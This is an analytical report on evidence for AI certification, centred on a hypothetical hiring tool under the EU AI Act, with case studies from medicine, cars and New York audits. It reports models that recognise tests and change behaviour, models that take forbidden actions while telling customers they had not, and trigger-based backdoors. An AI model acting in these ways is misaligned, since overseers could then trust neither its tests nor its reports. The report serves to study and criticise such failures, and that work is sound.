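Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks have both improved. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, within a distance of 0.5, but only 12% within 3. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version of smoothing that certifies more images correctly and works nearly ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-bounded networks to billions of weights.

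Certified accuracy still lags well behind ordinary accuracy. One earlier network compared with *LipNeXt* classified 41.2% of images correctly on a difficult test of small photographs. The share both correct and certified fell from 29.0% to 12.1% as the certified distance increased.

These methods would currently do little for the ranking tool. Standard attention layers have no such limit on how quickly their output can change, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for image networks. Researchers have started to certify text classifiers against a few edits, such as changed characters. That could protect an applicant who makes a typing error, but rewriting a CV from bullet points into paragraphs involves far more edits.

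A robustness certificate can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the code that implements the theorem may be flawed. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that researchers found in a program for certifying networks. In one demonstration, the program certified a network's answers as stable for 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits. The researchers could still find altered images, within the distance certified as safe, that changed the answers. Anyone relying on a robustness certificate should therefore ask who checked the program that issued it.

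### What 3,000 clean tests show

Behavioural tests avoid many of these problems because they observe what a system does. But they cover only a sample of cases, and a simple calculation shows how much evidence a perfect score provides.

Suppose the ranking tool fails with probability p each time. The chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than about 3/n, this chance is below 5%. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

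After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If employers use the tool for a million applications, that limit would allow 1,000 failures. The test results are also consistent with no failures at all. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and in hiring they often are not. Suppose the company tests 100 applications for each of 30 job adverts. If a strangely worded advert causes the tool to mishandle every application for that job, the company has in effect run 30 tests instead of 3,000, and the limit is about 10%. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs of profiles came from only 6,006 job adverts, so they calculated the uncertainty by advert instead of treating every pair as independent.

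The tests must also represent the applications the tool will receive. A limit measured on office jobs does not apply to warehouse jobs, however large the sample.

Testers also have to recognise a failure, which is harder than counting crashes. In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5-turbo made the same decision about both applicants in about 94% of pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Each rejection might look reasonable by itself, so a tester who checked applications one at a time could pass all of them and miss the pattern.

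Scoring can mislead in other ways. Huyut found that in 26% of violations, the model carried out a forbidden action while telling the customer that it had not. An assessor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so assessors need the action logs for systems that take actions. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on several tests. A test report should therefore include the questions and the scoring method as well as the result.

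### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same in a test as in use, which is no longer a safe assumption for advanced language models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models can often tell test conversations from real ones, and that this sometimes changes their behaviour. In experiments from 2025, researchers altered models' internal activity or written reasoning to strengthen or weaken the idea that they were being tested. This changed the models' behaviour in situations relevant to safety, although the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Other researchers found at most small effects on the answers of models with published weights.

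A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's Claude models, after each conversation, whether it had been a test. The older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An assessor who looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

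Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models studied. A simple detector could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a model can process two kinds of prompt differently without treating one of them as a test.

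To check for recognition itself, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods. None did consistently better than chance, even though many tests contained obvious clues.

Nobody has shown that a hiring tool ranks people more fairly because it detects an audit. The concern is still reasonable, since audits often use pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and real employers seldom receive such pairs. Detection might partly explain why the models in Karvonen and Marks' study looked fair in simple tests and biased in realistic ones, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Testers can reduce the risk by using past applications in the employer's usual format and removing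 anything that identifies the exercise as a test. Results from real use provide a further check, but only after people have been affected.

### Claims that match the evidence

The table shows what each kind of evidence can support if the work behind it is sound.

| Evidence | What it can support | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of an organisation | The company follows its procedures for testing, release and complaints | A fair sample of records, and procedures worth following |
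| Review of a system's design | The design includes certain safeguards and should make certain actions impossible | An installed system that matches the design |
| Formal proof | The system, as described, always satisfies an exact specification | The right specification and true assumptions |
| Robustness certificate | One answer stays the same under small changes of one kind | Correct code and, for smoothing, a small chance of error |
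| Behavioural tests | The failure rate of one version is below a stated limit for similar inputs | Independent and representative cases, sound scoring, and no change in behaviour during tests |

These kinds of evidence work best together, for example in a safety case. For version 4, the company should use the design to block actions that the tool never needs, such as deleting applications, and use tests to measure how well it ranks people. It could then replace "certified architecture" with a statement such as "The model cannot change or delete applications, and we checked this on the installed system. In 3,000 independent tests on German-language warehouse applications, we found no failures of the kind defined in our report, so the failure rate is probably below 0.1%."

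An employer could check both sentences and would know that neither covers applications in Polish. It could also work out that the tool might still fail one applicant in a thousand, and have its recruiters read a random sample of the applications the tool ranked low. The statement would apply to version 4 as tested, and the company would have to reconsider it after any change to the model, prompt or tools.

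## What happens to a certificate when the system changes

A software provider may patch its product every week and replace the language model inside it twice a year. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool completes its internal control, signs a declaration of conformity, and first sells version 3.2 in January 2028, after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools have started to apply. It can then change the tool without repeating the assessment, unless the change is a "substantial modification".

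### The legal test

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change made after a system goes on sale or into service is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only an existing customer will use the modified system.

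As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. If the ranking tool adjusted its scoring every week in response to recruiters' choices, the company could state in advance which scores may change, by how much, and which tests the tool must still pass.

The definition also exempts planned changes to systems that do not learn in use. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that plans for more changes faces fewer reassessments later. CERRE, the research organisation that published the paper, had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

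The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that calls for reassessment. The recital covers changes that "may affect" compliance, whereas the definition covers only those that do. Under the recital's wording, the company might have to reassess the tool before it knew whether a new operating system affected compliance. The article is the binding text, but courts use recitals to interpret it.

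The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Until it publishes them, the best source is the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules. As Schnurr explains, the Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

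### When two systems count as the same

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects the legal question to the old philosophical question of whether a thing remains the same when its parts change. One of his examples is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations stop being useful to clinicians. The provider insists that the system is still the same, but many clinicians disagree.

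In Ferrario's account, a system remains the same over time if it keeps three things:

- its function, meaning what it is designed to do;
- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements that define when it is working properly;
- its "trustworthiness level", a summary of how well it meets those requirements.

The new constraints and explanations alter the emergency software's profile, so it fails this test unless the provider planned the changes in advance. Ferrario argues that the AI Act follows a similar logic. The initial assessment fixes a purpose and requirements, and the law treats the system as a new one once it is substantially modified.

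He criticizes the Act for having no test for whether two systems that exist at the same time are the same system, at least when they are not part of a regulated product. Suppose a reseller offers the ranking tool under another name, with a different interface. If an authority finds that the original discriminates, it has to decide whether its order should also cover the reseller's version.

Ferrario is right about the gap, and the July 2026 amendments made it more important by exempting further units of the "same type and model" as an older system without defining either term. But his solution is too coarse. If two systems fail any of his three tests, he concludes that evidence about one does not carry over to the other, when some of it might. If the reseller changed only the interface, the original's error rates would still apply, but a study of how recruiters respond to its warnings would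 not.

The summary level can also stay the same when one dimension gets worse. Suppose it gives accuracy and fairness equal weight, and an update moves accuracy from 80 to 90 points and fairness from 80 to 70. The average is still 80, so the tool could count as the same system even though it treats people less fairly. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline on one dimension may be tolerable if the others stay high. But under the Act, a system must meet every requirement, so better accuracy cannot make up for unlawful bias. A designer could add a minimum score for fairness, but that minimum would then largely decide whether the updated tool counts as the same system.

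### Four changes to the ranking tool

Under the Blue Guide's approach, a patch that closes a hole through which outsiders could read applications is maintenance as long as it doesn't affect compliance, and the software company remains the responsible provider. But the patch may have side effects. If it replaces the component that reads PDF files and the new one garbles Polish letters, it has changed the rankings. The company can check for such effects by running the same thousand applications through both versions.

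The decision threshold can be changed without new code. For example, the employer could use the settings menu to forward only the top tenth of applications instead of the top fifth. In the company's tests, forwarding the top fifth produced a gap of about 17 percentage points between the shares of suitable men and suitable women forwarded. If the top tenth contains nine of the 20 suitable women and 26 of the 30 suitable men, the gap grows to about 42 points.

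If the company assessed this setting and the instructions allow it, the employer remains a deployer. If the setting was not foreseen and affects compliance, the employer has made a substantial modification, and Article 25 makes the employer the provider of the modified tool. It is unclear whether a company has "foreseen" every setting its menu offers. Schnurr lists this kind of reconfiguration among the cases that need guidance. The company could avoid the dispute by offering only settings it has tested.

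In the third change, the supplier updates the underlying language model. This is a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the company did not plan for it. The company is responsible for the tool because it sells the tool under its own name. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, suppliers can be fined if they break their duty to share information with the company.

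Responsibility is less clear if the supplier changes the model without warning. Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so a literal reading could make the supplier the provider of a hiring tool it has never seen. It seems more natural to hold the software company responsible for relying on a component it does not control. The company should use a fixed version of the model and test any replacement before switching.

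Those tests need to be broad, because training a model on one task can change its answers on unrelated ones, as Betley and colleagues showed by training models to write insecure code. In 2025 the team also reported on models trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. These models gave harmful answers to other questions mainly when the trigger was present, so even a broad retest without it could have missed the problem.

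The tests also need to be large. The racial bias that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo was only about two percentage points. A test of 200 pairs of applicants would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points, too wide to detect a bias that small. With 5,000 independent pairs, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

The last change is to use the tool for promotions. Schnurr describes a retailer that reconfigures a hiring tool to evaluate its own employees from performance reviews and attendance records, though nobody had trained or validated the model on such data. The Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use, so he considers this kind of change substantial. The retailer would become the provider and have to carry out its own conformity assessment, normally with the original provider's help.

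The answer is less certain if the employer uploads its employees' files without altering the tool. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, and a substantial modification requires a "change to an AI system". The employer could argue that it has changed neither the purpose nor the system, and has only ignored the instructions for use. If that is right, the employer would still be in breach of its duties as a deployer, but nobody would have to assess the tool for promotions. Guidelines should close this gap, because employees need the same protection whether or not the employer altered the tool.

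### Small updates and connected systems

Minor updates can add up to a major change. Suppose the company accepts any update that widens the gap between women and men by no more than one percentage point. After eight updates, the gap could be eight points wider, even though each update met the rule. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of whether small updates have added up to a substantial change, but warns of the extra burden. A less burdensome safeguard is to compare every new version with the one originally assessed, not only with its predecessor.

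A change to one system can also make another less reliable. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second program uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The maker of the first program improves its accuracy for elderly patients, following a plan declared in advance. The estimates now mean something slightly different, so the second program may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The second program's code and documents have not changed, and it is unclear who would have to reassess the combination.

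### Agents that change during use

Suppose version 5 of the ranking tool is an agent that invites candidates to interviews and keeps notes on recruiters' decisions. After three months, it has recorded that recruiters in Hamburg rarely invite people with gaps in their CVs, and it starts to rank such people lower, although its code and weights have not changed since the company tested them.

In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) count this kind of accumulated memory as adaptation after deployment. The Act's exception for learning systems might therefore cover it, but only if the company determined in advance what the memory could change. They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This seems right, because a company without a record of the changes cannot show that they stayed within the planned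 limits. Their conclusion does not rule out agents whose memory the company can log, restrict and reset. The company should also test the agent with the notes it has built up at real employers, since a test with an empty memory would miss the problem in Hamburg.

External tools can also alter a system's risk, according to Schnurr. If the company lets the agent search social media, for example, it has added a function. If the agent can find and connect tools by itself, it may gain functions without anyone deciding to add them. The company could prevent this with a fixed list of permitted tools, enforced by ordinary software outside the language model.

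An agent's purpose can drift too. A general office agent told to reduce staff turnover might start ranking employees for promotion without being asked to. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case because it assumes that someone deliberately changed the purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help decide whether the agent is high-risk, but not whether its developer or the employer must assess it. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

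### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that no new submission is needed for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

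Suppose the plan for software that reads mammograms covers yearly retraining and two more scanner models. The protocol requires that the software detect at least 90% of tumours overall and that its detection rate in dense breast tissue fall by no more than two percentage points.

| Change | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new scans, with all tests passed | Release it without a new submission |
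| Support for the two scanner models, with all tests passed | Release it without a new submission |
| Retraining that raises overall detection to 93% but lowers detection in dense tissue by five points | Not release it under the plan |
| Detection of a different disease | Make a new submission, because the intended use has changed |

A provider can use the AI Act's rule on planned changes in much the same way. But while the FDA's reviewers can reject a vague plan or a weak test before the device goes on sale, the maker of the ranking tool approves its own plan. It could write "we may adopt newer language models" and later argue that it had foreseen the update. An authority could dispute this only once the tool was on sale.

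The FDA approves a change plan, which sets out the method for making changes, but does not review each resulting version. If the planned test data include few women with dense breast tissue, a harmful update could pass every year. The plan therefore needs tests as good as those in the original assessment, preferably with data the manufacturer did not use to develop the update.

### Monitoring and incident reports

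Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. They must use the data to check whether the system still complies and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the plan, but the European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before obligations start for providers of hiring tools.

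Monitoring can reveal rare failures that earlier tests missed. If the ranking tool mishandles one application in 10,000, a test of 3,000 applications has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case. A million real applications would include about 100. Monitoring can also reveal changes outside the software, such as a new application form, a different mix of applicants, or recruiters who have stopped checking the tool's suggestions.

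The Hamburg employer cannot learn all of this from normal use, because recruiters never interview most of the people the tool ranks low and so do not learn which of them would have been suitable. It could find out by having recruiters read a random tenth of the low-ranked applications. With 900 applications a month and a cut-off at the top fifth, this means 72 extra applications a month, or 864 a year. If the tool wrongly ranked 1% of these applicants low, the recruiters should find about nine mistakes a year, which is enough to show that there is a problem but too few to compare small groups of applicants.

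Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers must report "serious incidents" to an authority. These are incidents, including malfunctions, that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination by the ranking tool could fall into the last group. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and for some widespread or infrastructure incidents. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

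The reporting duty depends on someone noticing the incident, and rejected applicants can rarely tell that the tool discriminated against them. Without active monitoring, the ranking tool could discriminate for years and its maker would know of nothing to report.

After an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the software company replaced the language model the day after a complaint, it might be impossible to reproduce the ranking. The company should therefore keep a copy of every version it releases, with its settings.

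### Systems sold before the rules apply

If the first customer had received version 3.2 in November 2027, Article 111(2) would have exempted the tool from assessment until its design changed significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, but not practices the Act prohibits.

"Significant changes in their designs" is a different test from substantial modification. The usual definition of substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, which an older system never had. A system would probably keep its exemption after a small security patch, but might well lose it if the provider replaced the language model. Using the tool for promotions changes its purpose but perhaps not its design, so it is unclear whether the exemption would survive. "Unit" is also hard to apply to software that runs on the provider's servers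 and changes every week for all customers at once.

The exemption gives companies a reason to delay improvements. If a new model would make version 3.2 fairer but count as a significant design change, the company would have to complete the whole conformity assessment before releasing it. The Act would not require an assessment if the company kept the old model. Legislators could reduce this incentive by setting a compliance deadline for every exempt system, as they have for those used by public authorities.

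An exempt tool is legal to sell, but its provider has not had to check it against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration or register it. The provider also has no duty under the Act to monitor the tool or report serious incidents, because the exemption covers nearly the whole Act. Equality and data protection law still apply. The lack of an assessment does not show that the tool is worse than a newer one, and its provider may have years of results from real use. An employer can require those results, broken down by group and version, before buying the tool.

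## How approved systems have performed in use

No field record exists for systems assessed under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply yet. The available evidence comes from products such as cars, medical software, hiring tools and robotaxis that authorities or auditors examined under other rules. Such a product may perform badly because the approval did not cover the problem, the assessment was weak, the product changed later, or because of how people use it. These causes need different remedies. Stricter tests before sale, for example, would do little for a hospital whose staff misuse good software.

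### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it, including its exhaust emissions. Until 2017 the emissions test took place entirely in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance. American regulators used different patterns but also relied on laboratory tests.

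Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests in both Europe and North America. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable emissions equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software that detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

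The approval had covered the right cars and the right pollutant. The weakness was in the test, which the cars' software could easily recognise. Volkswagen also deceived the authorities, as PIP did with its breast implants, but deception explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road. Many other manufacturers' diesel cars emitted several times the limit in normal driving, often without proof of illegal software. An engine tuned for a short, gentle laboratory cycle can pollute more on a motorway even without such software.

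The EU added a road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017. It later gave the Commission the power to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers. An assessor could check the ranking tool in a similar way by buying access as an ordinary customer, so the provider would not know which applications were tests.

### Three authorised products at one hospital

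Products from honest makers can also do much worse in a new setting than their approval might suggest. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues tested three products designed to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, all with CE marking and FDA clearance. They ran the products on 3,902 emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital that used none of them, and compared the results with those of the two radiologists who had originally read each scan. Experts then reviewed every scan that any radiologist or product had flagged, and confirmed bleeding in 176.

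| Reader | Bleeds missed, out of 176 | False alarms, out of 3,726 scans without a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 68 | 105 |
| Product B | 64 | 94 |
| Aidoc | 17 | 39 |
| First radiologist, usually a trainee | 24 | 21 |
| Second radiologist | 8 | 17 |

Aidoc found 90% of the bleeds, while the other two products, whose makers asked for anonymity, found 61% and 64%. A hospital that checked only for CE marking and FDA clearance would have had no reason to prefer one over another. The choice matters even if a radiologist also reads every scan. Of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed, Aidoc caught 17 and the other two products caught three each.

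These results come from one hospital, where the products ran with their makers' default settings. The experts did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had marked clear, so the study would not have counted a bleed that all of them missed, and the true miss rates could be somewhat higher.

The study does not show why two of the products did so badly. Their makers may have tested them on easier scans, or the hospital's patients and scanners may have differed from those in the original tests. Some drop in performance seems to be normal. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* found that commercial products detected about eight fewer bleeds in every hundred in real clinical settings than in controlled tests. The drop was nearly as large for research software that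 was not on the market.

Software that looks for broken bones shows signs of a larger drop. According to *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*, three such products for CT scans found 90% to 93% of fractures in the tests behind their FDA authorisation, which used 186 to 611 images each. One of the three was for broken necks. *SpineMAE* lists two published evaluations of Aidoc's neck-fracture software, in which it found 55% and 76% of fractures. The authorised neck product and the one evaluated may not be the same, so these figures are only a reason to look more closely. Aidoc did best in Stockholm, so they also suggest that a company's good result with one product is a poor guide to how its next will perform.

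### What a hospital can find out before buying

A hospital could protect itself by reading independent studies, if any exist. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues updated the survey in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), which covers 173 products, and found that 66% had at least one paper published by March 2023. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%, so the earlier lack of papers was partly because the products were new.

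More than half of the newer papers measured how accurately the software reads images by itself. Only 31% of products had any published study of whether the software improves radiologists' diagnoses, changes treatment, helps patients or saves money. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the company selling the product, and 16% followed patients forward in time instead of using old scans.

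EU law requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence but not to publish it, so a notified body may have seen a good study that no hospital can read. The surveys therefore cover only evidence that outsiders can check, and a missing paper does not mean that the assessment was weak. Since the second survey, researchers have published two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, which Antonissen and colleagues count as high-level evidence from real use. Such studies are still rare in other areas. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests a similar shortage for products cleared by the FDA.

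### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls seem to be a more direct record of failure. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

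Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices that took the same 510(k) route. This figure is a share of recalls rather than of devices, and one device could account for many recalls. Nearly 97% of the devices went through their first year without a recall. Many AI devices were also too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early ones.

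Lee and colleagues found that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. This points to weak assessment, because manufacturers can get 510(k) clearance without testing a device on patients. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Publicly traded companies may also sell to more hospitals and have more staff to investigate complaints. If so, they would find more faults even in equally good products.

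A second study makes the link between validation and recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 with a recall. Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Most of this gap disappeared when the team adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the margins of error were wide enough that there may be no difference.

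Recall rates differed more clearly by type of product. Manufacturers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of those that were software alone. A scanner has physical parts that can break, and a software company can often fix a fault with an update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count such updates either.

Ren and colleagues also looked at safety reports and manufacturers' notices. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872. Clearer instructions or a trial with ordinary staff might have prevented the problems in use, but a better test of the software's accuracy would not necessarily have done so. The numbers are small, and the reports do not prove that misuse caused the recalls.

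### Bias audits in New York

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates "impact ratios" for sex and for race or ethnicity. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the auditor does not certify that the tool is fair.

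For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same ranking tool in slightly different ways and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

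Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, however, people in the auditing business estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because a rejected applicant could use it in court, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The published audits may therefore be the better ones. They also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small.

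Even a complete set of audits would leave much unknown. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. In Hamburg, an audit of the tool alone would not show that the application form has no field for a forklift licence.

The city did little to make up for these gaps. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of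 the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. As Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells AI audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business.)

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to receive such evidence, because its hotline lost most of the test calls. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Its approach may be changing, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis,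 and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

The AI Act may run into the same problems New York had, because it also lets providers decide whether some exemptions apply and relies heavily on authorities to act after a system is sold. But the Act requires providers of hiring tools to register, so authorities will at least have a list of companies to inspect.

### A permit suspended in California

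Authorities can act much faster when a failure happens in public. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is normally a safety measure, but the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact.

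California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

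Test driving before approval would probably not have revealed the software fault. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver. To show with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without one. An assessor could instead have asked how the car checks that nobody is underneath before it moves off after a collision. Answering that question would take a simulation or a dummy on a test track, and very few miles.

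The case also shows that surveillance depends heavily on the company being monitored. The department could suspend the permits quickly because the crash was public knowledge, but it needed Cruise's video to find out what the car had done.

### Whether certification reduces harm

Defenders of certification can argue that these cases show the system working, since authorities caught Volkswagen, manufacturers recalled faulty devices and California took Cruise's cars off the road. The assessments may also have stopped many worse products from reaching the market, and any accidents prevented this way would not appear in the news.

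The strength of the first part of the argument depends on who found the problem and how long it took. In California the authority acted within about three weeks. Volkswagen had sold its cars for years before university researchers, who had no role in approving them, measured the emissions on the road. In Ren and colleagues' study, half the recalled devices had been on the market for more than 15 months before the recall, and Lee and colleagues found that 59% of recalls were still unresolved when their study ended. New York's complaints system hardly worked. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for street crashes but much less convincing for unfair rankings that nobody notices.

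The point about prevented failures is correct, but it is not evidence by itself. If few failures mean that certification prevents harm, and many failures mean that surveillance is catching them, no result could count against certification. Better evidence could come from assessors' records of how many products they refused, how many applicants withdrew, and which faults manufacturers had to correct before receiving a certificate. If a notified body reported that it had made a third of its applicants fix a serious fault, this would be good evidence that its assessments matter, provided outsiders could check what counted as serious.

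Recall counts don't reliably measure how safe approved products are, partly because they depend on how hard people look for dangerous ones. Suppose one country approves 100 products, of which ten are dangerous, and its weak surveillance finds two of them. A stricter country also approves 100 products, of which five are dangerous, and finds four. The stricter country has twice as many recalls, even though it approved half as many dangerous products and has only one still in use, compared with eight in the first country.

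Recalls also measure harm poorly. A manufacturer may recall a device over a labelling error that hurt nobody, while software that reads scans and misses a third of all bleeds may never be recalled if doctors blame themselves for the missed cases. More fundamentally, both recall studies covered only FDA-authorised devices. They can compare different kinds of authorised device, but measuring the effect of authorisation would require a group of similar devices that lacked it.

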